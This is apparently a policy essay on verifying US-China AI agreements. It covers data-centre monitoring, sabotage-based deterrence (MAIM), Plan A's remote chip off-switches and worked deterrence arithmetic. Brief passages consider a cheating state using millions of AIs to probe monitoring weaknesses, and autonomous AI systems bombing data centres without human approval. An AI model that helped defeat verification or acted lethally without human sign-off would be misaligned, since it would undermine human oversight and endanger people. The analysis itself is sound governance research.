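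Neither three nor seven inspections a year was obviously the right number. As an invented example, suppose that 100 tremors in a year look suspicious and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose at random, three visits have a 14% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven have a 31% chance. Good intelligence would improve both figures. But arithmetic alone can't establish that 14% is too low and 31% is enough, because that depends on how much harm a few secret tests would do, how much the Soviets would fear being caught, and how dangerous the world would be without a ban.

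*The Politics of Verification* (1999), Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban debates, treats disputes over verification as political struggles over the value of cooperating with an adversary as well as technical problems. Better seismometers could narrow disagreement about what inspectors would detect, but they could not settle whether a ban was worth some risk of cheating. In the 1970s American officials asked for "adequate" verification, and Reagan's officials later insisted on "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms-control advisers, explained in 1988 that this meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit, so someone still has to decide which violations are significant.

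People who start with different levels of suspicion can read the same monitoring report very differently, even if they all do the arithmetic correctly. In the earlier example, an official who began with a 10% suspicion ended at 1.2% after a clean report. A colleague who began at 50% would still see a 9.5% chance of a breach and might call the monitoring inadequate. After an alarm, that colleague would be 95% sure that A had cheated, while someone who began at 1% would put the chance at 15% and suspect a faulty sensor.

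Proposals for monitoring AI also leave open how much confidence is enough. IAPS defines verification of chip exports as finding out "with a high degree of confidence" whether anyone has broken the rules, but doesn't put a number on it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a similar gap in Washington. Several people told her that America needed a bigger lead over China before it could regulate the speed of its own AI development, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how big. She argues that the answer depends more on perceived threats than on test scores. If she is right, officials who already fear losing a race to China may never find its monitoring data good enough.

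The two governments could make later disputes less bitter by writing down some standards in advance, such as how many missing chips would justify an inspection. Setting those standards would still be political, but negotiators would argue about them before either side had accused the other of cheating.

### Data centres, mobile devices and weapons

The Oxford Martin School's report gives the most systematic forecast of which AI agreements states could verify. It compares what was possible in 2025 with what might be possible after five years of serious effort.

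| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
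| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits in the first two rows arise because a state has to accept some risk that its rival will misuse what the state sends.

The Oxford researchers were optimistic about verifying rules for data centres, even under difficult conditions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. They still thought that states could verify the rules within a few years by installing specialised monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides had checked.

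The five years in the table depend mainly on a serious effort, and they begin when governments start paying for the work. Friedman points out that Plan A's own assessment of verification, published a year later, concedes that many essential systems do not yet exist. Cost seems unlikely to be the obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

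The Oxford researchers are much more doubtful about verifying AI in mobile devices, especially weapons. A data centre stays in one place and holds thousands of chips, so one set of monitoring equipment can cover a lot of computation. But a drone may carry only one small chip, and an army may own 100,000 drones. An inspector who opened one could learn how to jam it or shoot it down, and its owner could load a different model the next day. Five more years of research might produce better sensors, but it wouldn't make armies more willing to let rivals examine their weapons.

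This is awkward for the 30-day example, because B most wants to know about military deployment. If A's army ran its new model in a declared data centre, power meters and chip records would give B some evidence of it. If the army put a smaller version on its drones, B would probably have to rely on spies or examine the wreckage of a drone A had already used.

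## How monitoring can still give a rival power to halt deployments

A state can threaten a rival on evidence that falls well short of proof. On day 10 of the 30-day example, State B may be unsure what State A's new model can do, but it knows when the launch is due and may know which data centre will run the model. That is enough for B to threaten the data centre unless A cancels the launch.

### Deterrence by sabotage

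Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence that relies on threats like this one. A state would limit its own AI development and threaten to sabotage rivals that did not do the same, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch its nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate with its own.

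The argument for MAIM starts with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to it could probably dominate its rivals completely, and that those rivals could not rely on promises. Russia, for instance, would not be much reassured if the United States said its system was only for peaceful purposes. Powerful states would therefore see a rival's monopoly as an imminent threat to their existence and would want to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none gains much by starting such a project.

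MAIM's proponents also want states to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see inside them. B has no reason to attack if it can see that A is nowhere near superintelligence, but if A is close, B can use the same access to choose targets. A keeps its legal right to deploy, but B has a de facto veto over certain projects because everyone expects B to wreck them.

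Data centres are already targets in war. The OECD's *Conflict in Middle East Disrupts AI Data Centers and Infrastructure* (2026) lists attacks on Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that caused physical damage and disrupted services. These attacks took place in a conflict that was already under way, so they are weak evidence that a state would start a conflict over an AI model.

Critics doubt that MAIM would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence did. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that red lines are unclear, visibility is poor, it is hard to know who carried out an attack, and the victim might be unable to retaliate. They also find it unclear whether MAIM's proponents are predicting how states will behave or recommending how they should.

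A red line is an action that a state says it will answer with force. Launching a missile is a clear one. Proponents say the most plausible red line for AI is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. But a company can automate its research gradually, and outsiders may struggle to tell how far it has gone. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much faster the models were improving. A rival relying on satellites and a few spies would presumably make a less accurate estimate.

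MIRI also questions whether sabotage could set a rival back much. If A has copied its model to another site, or its engineers remember how they trained it, destroying one data centre might delay A by only a few months, even though B would have risked a war to do it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM also works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A president who has never taken the threat seriously won't be deterred by it, and B would then have to attack or admit it was bluffing. The paper adds that prolonged deterrence might encourage states to build AI that strongly favours its own side and polices rivals, which could make the AI more dangerous to everyone. But it doesn't recommend abandoning deterrence, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

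In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM depends on rivals observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. A monitoring agreement would make that observation easier, even between governments that had never endorsed MAIM. A might join to reassure B and in doing so give B the information it needed to make a credible threat.

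### When data calm a rival and when they provoke it

A simple model shows how the same monitoring could prevent an attack or encourage one. B compares the loss it expects to avoid by attacking with the cost of the attack:

gain from attacking = q × s × L − c

Here q is the probability B assigns to the deployment being a threat, s is the chance an attack would work, L is the loss B would avoid if it worked, and c is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. B attacks only if the gain is positive. The numbers below are invented, with L set to 100 and c to 30.

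| What B receives | q | s | B's gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring data | 0.6 | 0.4 | −6 |
| Reassuring data | 0.2 | 0.7 | −16 |
| Alarming data | 0.9 | 0.7 | +33 |
| Data that don't change B's suspicion | 0.6 | 0.7 | +12 |

In this example, any data raise B's chance of a successful attack from 0.4 to 0.7, because the records of A's work also help B find the right target. Reassuring data still make an attack less attractive than no data would, since B is fairly sure that it has little to fear, but alarming data make an attack worthwhile.

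The last row is more troubling, because B attacks even though it has learned nothing new about whether the model is dangerous. Without monitoring, B would have to be more than 75% sure of the threat for an attack to be worthwhile. Monitoring gives B a better target, which lowers that threshold to 43%.

The effect of monitoring also depends on how suspicious B is to begin with. Suppose B starts at 60% and expects the data to move it to either 20% or 90%. Those outcomes average 60% only if B thinks there is a 57% chance that the data will be alarming, so monitoring raises the chance of an attack from zero to 57%. If B starts at 80% and expects the same two outcomes, it would attack even without data, for a gain of 2. Monitoring then creates a 14% chance that reassuring data will make it hold back. So monitoring is most dangerous when B is worried but not quite worried enough to attack, and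 most useful when B is about to attack on weak evidence.

B may not have to attack if A believes the threat. Suppose the launch is worth 40 units to A, and a successful attack would prevent the launch and do 50 units of other damage. If attacks work 40% of the time, A should launch even if it is certain that B will attack, because its expected gain of 24 (0.6 × 40) is more than its expected loss of 20 (0.4 × 50). If better targeting data raise the success rate to 70%, A expects to gain 12 and lose 35, so it should back down, and B has a de facto veto.

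The model leaves out a lot, including smaller threats, mistakes, and A's chance to explain itself, but it shows that filtering matters for more than trade secrets. A report that tells B what A's AI model can do, without helping B disable the data centre, changes q but not s. If such a report left B's suspicion at 60%, it would give B no new reason to attack.

### Plan A's shared off-switches

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each state has to find its own way to sabotage the other. Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast, would build the means of destruction into the agreement through mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes MACD as a version of MAIM.

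Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, described two ways to let the United States and China halt each other's AI deployments in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first is a form of offline licensing in which the rival issues the licences. American chips would need regular "continue" messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. The second is physical. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo expects that staff would destroy the chips before they could be seized. He suggests using both methods.

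The second version is meant to make it less likely that an attack on data centres starts a world war. If China had to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, such a war could easily follow. An attack on a data centre in Mongolia would be very expensive for the United States, but it would kill few Americans and might leave room for the two countries to stop fighting.

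The off-switches would cover data centres built after the deal. Countries would keep adding chips during Plan A's slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, they could race faster than before. Kokotajlo gives the example of a project that is a year from superintelligence in 2029 but might be only a month away by 2033. Destroying the newer chips would return everyone to roughly where they started.

Plan A leaves each government to regulate its own companies and gives the rival no right to approve models, but each rival could still shut down most of the other's computing. Kokotajlo wants a middle ground, in which no country can get away with terrifying a major power, but countries are not limited to the AI that Washington or Beijing approves of. He wants destroying a rival's computing to have serious enough consequences that nobody would threaten it over a tariff.

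That loss makes the switch a poor way to stop an ordinary launch. In the 30-day example, B would be foolish to sacrifice its own data centres over a hacking model that it could defend against by patching its networks. But A can't be certain that B's leaders will act sensibly, so it might cancel a launch rather than take the risk.

A's chips would also stop if B simply failed to send a "continue" message, so a broken cable, a software fault or a dispute inside B's government could shut down A's data centres by accident. A would presumably want the chips to keep running for a month or so after the last message, to allow time for repairs. That grace period would also give A a month to race ahead after breaking the deal.

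### Forethought's three challenges

A month could be far too long, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The tinder is the computing power that countries would build up while they held back software progress. Davidson fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make such an explosion about five times as fast. The table applies this estimate to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

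| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Increase in speed | Time the explosion would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 15 hours |

The first challenge Davidson raises is detecting a violation in time. Even a few days might be too slow, or might let the cheat copy its model and methods to a safe place before losing its data centres. Kokotajlo answers that under Plan A, research logs would be published as the work happened, so rival companies and governments could all look for trouble at once. That should be much faster than a monthly audit, but it depends on honest logging. Davidson worries that a cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to find weaknesses in the monitoring, and he wants AI systems everywhere to refuse such work.

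Even if a rival detects cheating promptly, it still has to destroy the compute quickly. The cheating country might have secretly disabled the shutdown feature in its chips, or might send troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from the places that host its chips. Stopping a country that cheats gets harder when a third power catches up. If Europe put some of its data centres within America's reach and the rest within China's, the United States could no longer stop Europe without help from China, which might be working with Europe.

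Davidson is most worried that a government might not choose to destroy the compute. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Under MACD, the threat of destruction is meant to deter cheating, but the same fear of retaliation would keep China from destroying American data centres after the United States had broken the deal, because China would lose its own in return.

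The compute shares make China's choice even worse. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute, China 20%, and everyone else 45%. Countries also keep some chips in storage, out of reach of MACD, and these are divided as compute was before the deal, with 80% American, 8% Chinese and 12% belonging to everyone else. If China triggered MACD to punish an American violation, it would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. That would probably damage its own chance of winning the race that followed.

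Destroying data centres also wouldn't be enough, because a country with intact chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace them. Plan A would therefore make the factories and robots vulnerable to the rival too. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to destruction on that scale.

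Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be enormous but sees this as an advantage, since a country should only use MACD to prevent something even worse. He also accepts that a threat might fail. In his example, American companies make real progress on safety and a new president lets them build superintelligence. Other countries have doubts but expect it will probably turn out fine, so they leave the data centres alone. Kokotajlo thinks even this would be better than no deal, because the world would have gained several years to study the dangers, and governments would hold back only if they thought the risk was fairly low.

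This is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects disaster without a deal, but a less persuasive defence of the threat itself. Governments could misjudge the risk, which Kokotajlo calls his team's biggest concern, and the extra compute would leave them less time to correct the mistake. Davidson's point about retaliation also still applies. China could be certain that the United States was cheating and still prefer to race.

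One of Davidson's possible fixes is that, as the stock of compute grows, highly reliable AI systems would bomb data centres whenever they detected a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable and stop B's leaders from using it to bargain over unrelated matters. But a third of the alarms in the earlier example of 1,000 cases were false, and it would be frightening to connect even a far better detector to a bomb.

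Davidson leans towards a different slowdown, in which countries stop building chips and chip factories and let software improve gradually. If the deal then collapsed, nobody would have a huge stock of unused computing power, so there would be less need for a way to destroy it. Countries could also start this way and add chips later, whereas few would destroy valuable data centres they had already built. Kokotajlo finds this alternative reasonable but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also expects that some safety methods may need ten times as much computing power, which countries could supply more easily if they had kept building.

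### Who decides when the two sides disagree

Suppose a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI systems learn new skills while they work. Under Plan A, American regulators would see the research and might want to ban it, because they test models before release and couldn't test skills a model learned afterwards. Chinese regulators might think it was fine. In Plan A's scenario, the dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

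*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, calls Plan A only half a deal. The plan details how countries would see each other's compute and how they could destroy it, but it has no procedure for deciding which uses to allow. Countries would ban a practice if most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered it unsafe. The critic argues that states usually sign agreements to limit such contests of bargaining power. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a system for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't simply get its way.

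Kokotajlo replied in the comments that his team had debated how much structure to include, and that he would gladly adopt a better system if somebody proposed one. He thinks open research and MACD would be better than the present situation even if governments had to settle each case as it arose.

The critic answered that leaders in Washington and Beijing would be accepting a definite new danger, because each would put its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. China might one day calculate that it depended less on AI chips than the United States did, and destroy both countries' chips to gain an advantage. An unstable president might do it for no good reason. In nuclear deterrence, radar gives a clear warning by detecting missiles in flight, but a government deciding whether an intelligence explosion had begun would have to rely on experts who often disagree.

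The missing procedure would be hard to devise. If the United States and China had equal votes, they could deadlock, and if other countries broke the tie, both powers would fear losing. The critic thinks any rule acceptable to one would tend to be unacceptable to the other. Friedman made the related objection that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and would not simply provide land. Kokotajlo concedes that the host countries would gain some power over the chips, and that the talks could well fail over who was allowed to destroy what.

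Monitoring without a veto does have a simple decision procedure, which is that the state that built the model decides. In the 2031 example, the Americans could ask questions and make threats, but if the talks failed, the Chinese company would have the right to continue. Washington might find that intolerable, but each side would know in advance what would happen if they couldn't agree.

### Publicity, trade and chips

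B has gentler ways to pressure A than threatening to destroy its data centres. It could publish the model's test scores, if the agreement allowed that, and let A's customers and allies complain. This is quick and takes little effort, and it works best when the scores would alarm people other than B. If A's public is proud of the model, though, B's criticism might make it harder for A's leaders to back down.

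Kokotajlo expects most disputes under Plan A to involve ordinary measures such as tariffs, extra controls or a withheld invitation to the Olympics. A tariff that B announces on day 10 will hardly hurt A by day 30, so its effect depends on how much A fears the harm over the following year. Tariffs also cost B money, so B is less likely to impose one over every launch.

Control over chip supply gives a state more leverage, but it also works slowly. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes a voluntary US programme that lets preapproved data-centre operators import advanced American technology if they follow strict compliance rules. A government that grants approvals like these could threaten to withdraw them unless a foreign operator cancelled a deployment. Withdrawal would mainly affect the next model, or the number of people who could use the current one, because the chips the operator already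 had would keep working.

Plan A would also have the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, as Astral Codex Ten explains. If either government could hold up a delivery whenever it disliked the other's plans, it would have something close to a veto over future projects. A strict formula could prevent this by setting in advance how many chips each country received.

Repeated use weakens chip leverage. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that American export controls are pushing China to get more out of its existing hardware, partly by pooling computing power across the country. More than two governments also have this leverage. Friedman lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among those that would bargain for their own interests, so a third country could have more power over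 A's next data centre than B does.

Finally, B can stop sharing its own data, but as New START showed, this achieves little when the other side doesn't value the data. It would be a particularly odd response to an alarming launch, because if A stopped sharing in return, B would lose its ability to monitor the model just as A began using it.

These measures give A more to lose by launching, but none of them lets B stop a launch outright. Whether they amount to a de facto veto depends on how much A wants to launch. A small country that imports all its chips might have to give way to a threat that the United States or China could ignore.

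### Keeping monitoring from becoming a veto

Devices that only report, and a 30-day clock that keeps running while the two sides argue, would rule out both a technical veto and a legal one. They wouldn't prevent threats, though. To deter those, A needs to change what B expects to gain or lose by making them.

A could make an attack less likely to succeed by withholding details of a data centre's layout, or by keeping a spare copy of the model and enough chips to run it somewhere else. When the data is alarming, B's gain falls from +33 to −3 if an attack would work only 30% of the time. But B can photograph the largest data centres from space whatever A withholds, and it will want the spare site declared and monitored too. If A keeps the spare site secret, B may reasonably suspect that A is breaking the agreement.

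The two states could also reduce the harm that B expects from the launch. If B used the notice period to patch its power grid, and its expected loss fell from 100 to 40, its gain from attacking would drop to about −5 even after alarming data. A therefore has a selfish reason to help B's engineers, for instance by telling them which kinds of software the model breaks into best. This is probably the most attractive safeguard for a hacking model. It would help much less if B expected a superintelligence to dominate it, because B couldn't prepare for that in a month.

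The threat of retaliation would also help deter an attack. If B expected retaliation to raise its losses in an attack from 30 to 70, attacking would again bring a net loss, of 7. A and its allies could announce in advance how they would respond to sabotage of a declared data centre. But they would then have to follow through, possibly after an accident that only looked like sabotage.

The agreement could slow B's response by requiring it to raise its concerns with a joint commission, hear A's answer and wait, say, ten days before imposing trade measures. It could also forbid either side from using monitoring data to plan an attack. Nobody could enforce that ban in a crisis, but breaking a public promise might make it harder for B to win support from other countries.

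These safeguards only partly protect A's decision. A state that believes its survival is at stake will threaten or attack regardless of what it has signed, and it could do so even if there were no monitoring. A modest agreement can avoid making such threats or attacks easier.

### Deterring a breach without the power to stop it

A state that can't stop a rival's launch loses one way to punish cheating. In the 30-day example, A might hide a model, falsify its test scores or give notice late. B can't block the deployment, so it has to impose penalties afterwards that outweigh what A gained from the breach.

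Whether the threat of a penalty deters A from a breach depends on how much A stands to gain. If B would detect 80% of breaches, A would break even when the penalty for getting caught was a quarter of the gain from getting away with it (0.8 × 25 = 0.2 × 100). If giving notice late is worth 20 units to A, a penalty above 5 should be enough, and A might lose that much by damaging its reputation and missing out on B's next few warnings. If a secret model would bring a decisive military advantage worth 1,000 units, the penalty would have to exceed 250. Tariffs and bad publicity are unlikely to do that much damage, and A might not expect B to be able to punish it at all once the model was running.

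Davidson's third challenge shows that being able to stop a breach doesn't guarantee deterrence either. A threat to destroy everyone's data centres may be severe enough to deter A, but A may not believe that B would carry it out. A threat to suspend chip approvals is easier to believe, though a suspension would do less damage. For small breaches, the smaller penalty is probably better, because B can impose it more than once and relations can recover.

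Penalties can also get tougher in steps. B might respond to a first late notice with a formal complaint, to a second by delaying its own notices, and to a third by suspending chip exports. These penalties would suit repeated minor cheating, but they offer no protection against a single secret project large enough to change the balance of power. To deter such a project, B would have to rely on its own military and intelligence services, outside the agreement, and A would have to take B's threats seriously.

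## Why governments would accept or refuse the exchange

A government would join a monitoring agreement if it expected to learn more of value than it gave away. In War on the Rocks, Mark Daley gives three conditions under which two rivals could both expect this: both believe that AI development will continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and rushing to respond to a surprise would hurt a state more than keeping its work secret would help it. Daley assumes these conditions because verification can't create a shared interest where none exists, but he doesn't claim that they hold today.

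### The price of a warning

Suppose States A and B agree to give each other 30 days' notice of every major launch. In this invented example, a warning saves the state that receives it 30 units, because its engineers can patch their networks before an attack instead of during one. Giving a warning costs the sender 10 units, because it loses the advantage of surprise. If A makes a share p of the launches, it gains from the agreement only when

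(1 − p) × 30 > p × 10

This holds as long as A makes fewer than 75% of the launches. A leader can therefore send more warnings than it receives and still gain more than it loses from the exchange.

The result changes if a single launch could bring permanent dominance. A warning that saves B from domination takes away A's chance to dominate, so B's gain and A's loss might both be 300. A would then gain from the exchange only if it made fewer than half of the launches, so whichever state expected to be ahead would refuse.

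Experts disagree about whether a lead in AI lasts. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the American lead at about eight months and estimates that Chinese organisations will be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. It also thinks that what developers get out of each unit of training compute may be growing at least tenfold a year, so dangerous abilities would eventually spread widely. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues instead that an advantage in compute could grow into a durable lead, because more chips let a company run more experiments and find better methods, and its models increasingly help with that research.

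The United States has held only short leads over China in AI so far, despite having far more compute. But automated research is new, and an American official who expected it to widen the gap would have a good reason to delay any exchange of warnings.

### What a follower might want

The state that is behind receives most of the warnings, and it may want them for reasons that have little to do with safety. Its companies could learn from test scores what is now possible and which skills to work on. A launch date would help them time their own releases. Access to code or training records would help them far more, since it could save them months of failed experiments. The state would also gain some prestige from a treaty that treats it as the leader's equal.

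When Mythos appeared, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". An analyst in that position would badly want thirty days' notice of the next such model to defend Chinese networks. A Chinese AI company would want the same notice to help it catch up. A can't tell these motives apart by asking, so it would have to choose data useful for little besides defence, such as the kinds of software a model breaks into best.

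Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing won't accept a deal to slow AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place. They think the United States should therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The objection about second place is much weaker against monitoring alone, because China could exchange warnings with the United States and keep trying to overtake it.

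### With a veto, without one, or with nothing

Dropping the veto makes it much easier for the state deploying the model to agree, because it keeps its sovereignty and its companies can promise customers a launch date. But the warning is less useful to its rival, which can't use it to stop a dangerous model.

The table continues the invented example and assumes that A makes 70% of the launches. With a veto, a warning is worth 50 units to the receiver instead of 30, because the receiver can block the worst launches. The sender loses 40 units instead of 10, because the receiver may also block harmless, profitable launches.

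| Arrangement | Worth of a warning to the receiver | Cost to the sender | A's average gain per launch | B's average gain per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring without a veto | 30 | 10 | +2 | +18 |
| Monitoring with a veto | 50 | 40 | −13 | +23 |

B would most like a veto, but A would rather share nothing than grant one. Monitoring without a veto is the only arrangement here that leaves both better off than sharing nothing. A's gain is small enough that it would refuse if each notice also leaked secrets worth 3 units to A. B could then offer A something else in return for agreeing, since B has 18 units to gain.

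Most supporters of a veto care about stopping a deployment that would endanger both countries, but the model leaves out this benefit. If A believed that its own companies might release something catastrophic, it could value B's power to block them. Few governments seem to believe this about their own companies, and those that do can regulate them at home.

Even if the two states shared nothing, they could still watch each other with spies and satellites.

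Washington could slow American AI development on its own. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require this today with little preparation, and that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. But a slowdown would give Washington no information about what Chinese companies were doing, and those companies would gain more ground the less they depended on American work.

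### What Washington and Beijing have said

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. Donald Trump played down such calls the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Less than two weeks later his administration agreed to the incident channel, though its science adviser warned against any drift toward global governance. The administration therefore seems to object to foreign control but not to hearing about accidents, which leaves room for monitoring without a veto. But a president who believes the winner takes everything also believes that Daley's second condition is false, and he would have little reason to give a rival early notice of an American breakthrough.

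China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei's essay on 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI and that all parties should work together. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The essay asked for continued restrictions on chip sales to China, so these hostile responses don't show whether Beijing would accept a slowdown that bound both countries equally. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

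US chip restrictions make it harder to get China to agree to any proposal for cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thinks China's obvious question for Washington is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts Chinese access to the most advanced compute. One possible answer is an exchange of warnings, which requires no chip sales. But Chinese negotiators may well ask for chips as a condition of joining. American negotiators, who would be sending most of the warnings, may think China should be the one to make concessions.

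### What Anthropic wants

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among democracies, and then as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But he also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his conditions for a slowdown. It must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and Washington should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and protect American models from theft and copying.

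Amodei kept that position in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he welcomed the incident channel and called for the United States to coordinate with China on safety, but wanted to keep the export controls. He rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

In its May paper, Anthropic said it wanted the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. The company supports talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. It argues that a close race pressures companies to skip safety tests and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also complains that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025.

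This is a reasonable argument for why a comfortable leader might take more care, but a less convincing one for how the two countries would come to warn each other. A United States that was two years ahead would learn little from Chinese notices, and China would have good reason to fear that the American lead had become permanent. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would have to last, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Anthropic's answer to the last question is that China would have more incentive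 to cooperate, but China could also decide to steal more or build up other weapons.

### Chinese arguments for verifiable safety

Some Chinese scholars are more interested in verification than their government's public replies suggest. Dong, the Tsinghua University researcher whose article appeared in August, thinks rivals should cooperate before they rebuild trust, contrary to the usual advice. Cold War rivals inspected each other because they didn't trust each other. Dong wants outside parties to run repeatable tests of a model's most worrying abilities, such as writing attack code or deceiving people, before its release and to keep checking afterwards.

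Dong also explains why each capital doubts the other's safety claims. Beijing sees a testing system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Anthropic gave selected institutions early access to Mythos, and Dong thinks the choice followed political alliances more closely than safety records. Chinese safety pledges that outsiders can't check do little to reassure Washington, however sincere they are. Dong proposes that scientists from both countries and elsewhere design the tests together and decide what evidence a developer must produce before deployment. This would fit a no-veto agreement if each government enforced the requirement itself, but not if foreign scientists could reject the evidence.

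Other Tsinghua researchers would start more cautiously. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian recommends joint discussion of safety testing and better communication about serious incidents. Xiao worries most that one government could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao warns that the two countries will struggle in the near term to be open with each other about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities, and suggests beginning with less sensitive subjects. These researchers' proposals don't commit Beijing to anything, but American negotiators could at least find Chinese experts who have thought about the problem.

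### The accusation of copying

A company can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Many developers use it on their own models. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. In September 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, according to the Los Angeles Times. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

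American companies consider the damage large. IFP cites a US industry estimate that stopping the practice could add about seven months to the American lead, nearly doubling it. The estimate comes from an interested party, but American officials who accept it will expect Chinese companies to exploit anything else they are shown. Chinese officials, who believe the accusation is an excuse for containment, will expect Washington to use monitoring data to support its next accusation.

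The accusation of distillation is a weak argument against notices with a handful of test scores. Distillation requires large numbers of a model's answers, which a company already sells to its customers, and such a notice gives a rival almost nothing to train on. The accusation is a much stronger argument against whole-lab inspection, where inspectors could read the code and records behind the model.

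Verification might help with the dispute. IFP describes early research on showing whether a developer trained a model on a particular set of data. If the method worked against a developer determined to cheat, a Chinese company could show that it hadn't trained on an American model's answers without handing over all its training data. But the company would have to agree to the check, and one that had copied would refuse.

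### Different secrets, different companies

The United States probably has more to lose from revealing how its companies train models. China's concern would be revealing where it gets its chips. According to IFP, the White House says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which IFP calls the best current Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand that it accessed through a cloud service. IFP wants the US government to close this route. If China declared such sites under a monitoring agreement, it would show American officials which loopholes to close.

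The two governments could promise not to use declarations to enforce export controls, but China would find that hard to trust and members of Congress would have trouble defending it. A less ambitious agreement could leave out chip inventories and cover only launches and test scores. B would give up its best way to look for undeclared compute, but China would have less reason to refuse.

American and Chinese AI companies also have different relations with their governments. American AI companies are private, and they would bear most of the commercial risk of monitoring while their government received the warnings. They can sue, lobby Congress or delay compliance. Anthropic describes Chinese AI companies as under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party. Anthropic competes with those companies, and China's divided regulators may have less control than its description implies. Still,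 Beijing could probably order a company to admit inspectors with less public argument than Washington could.

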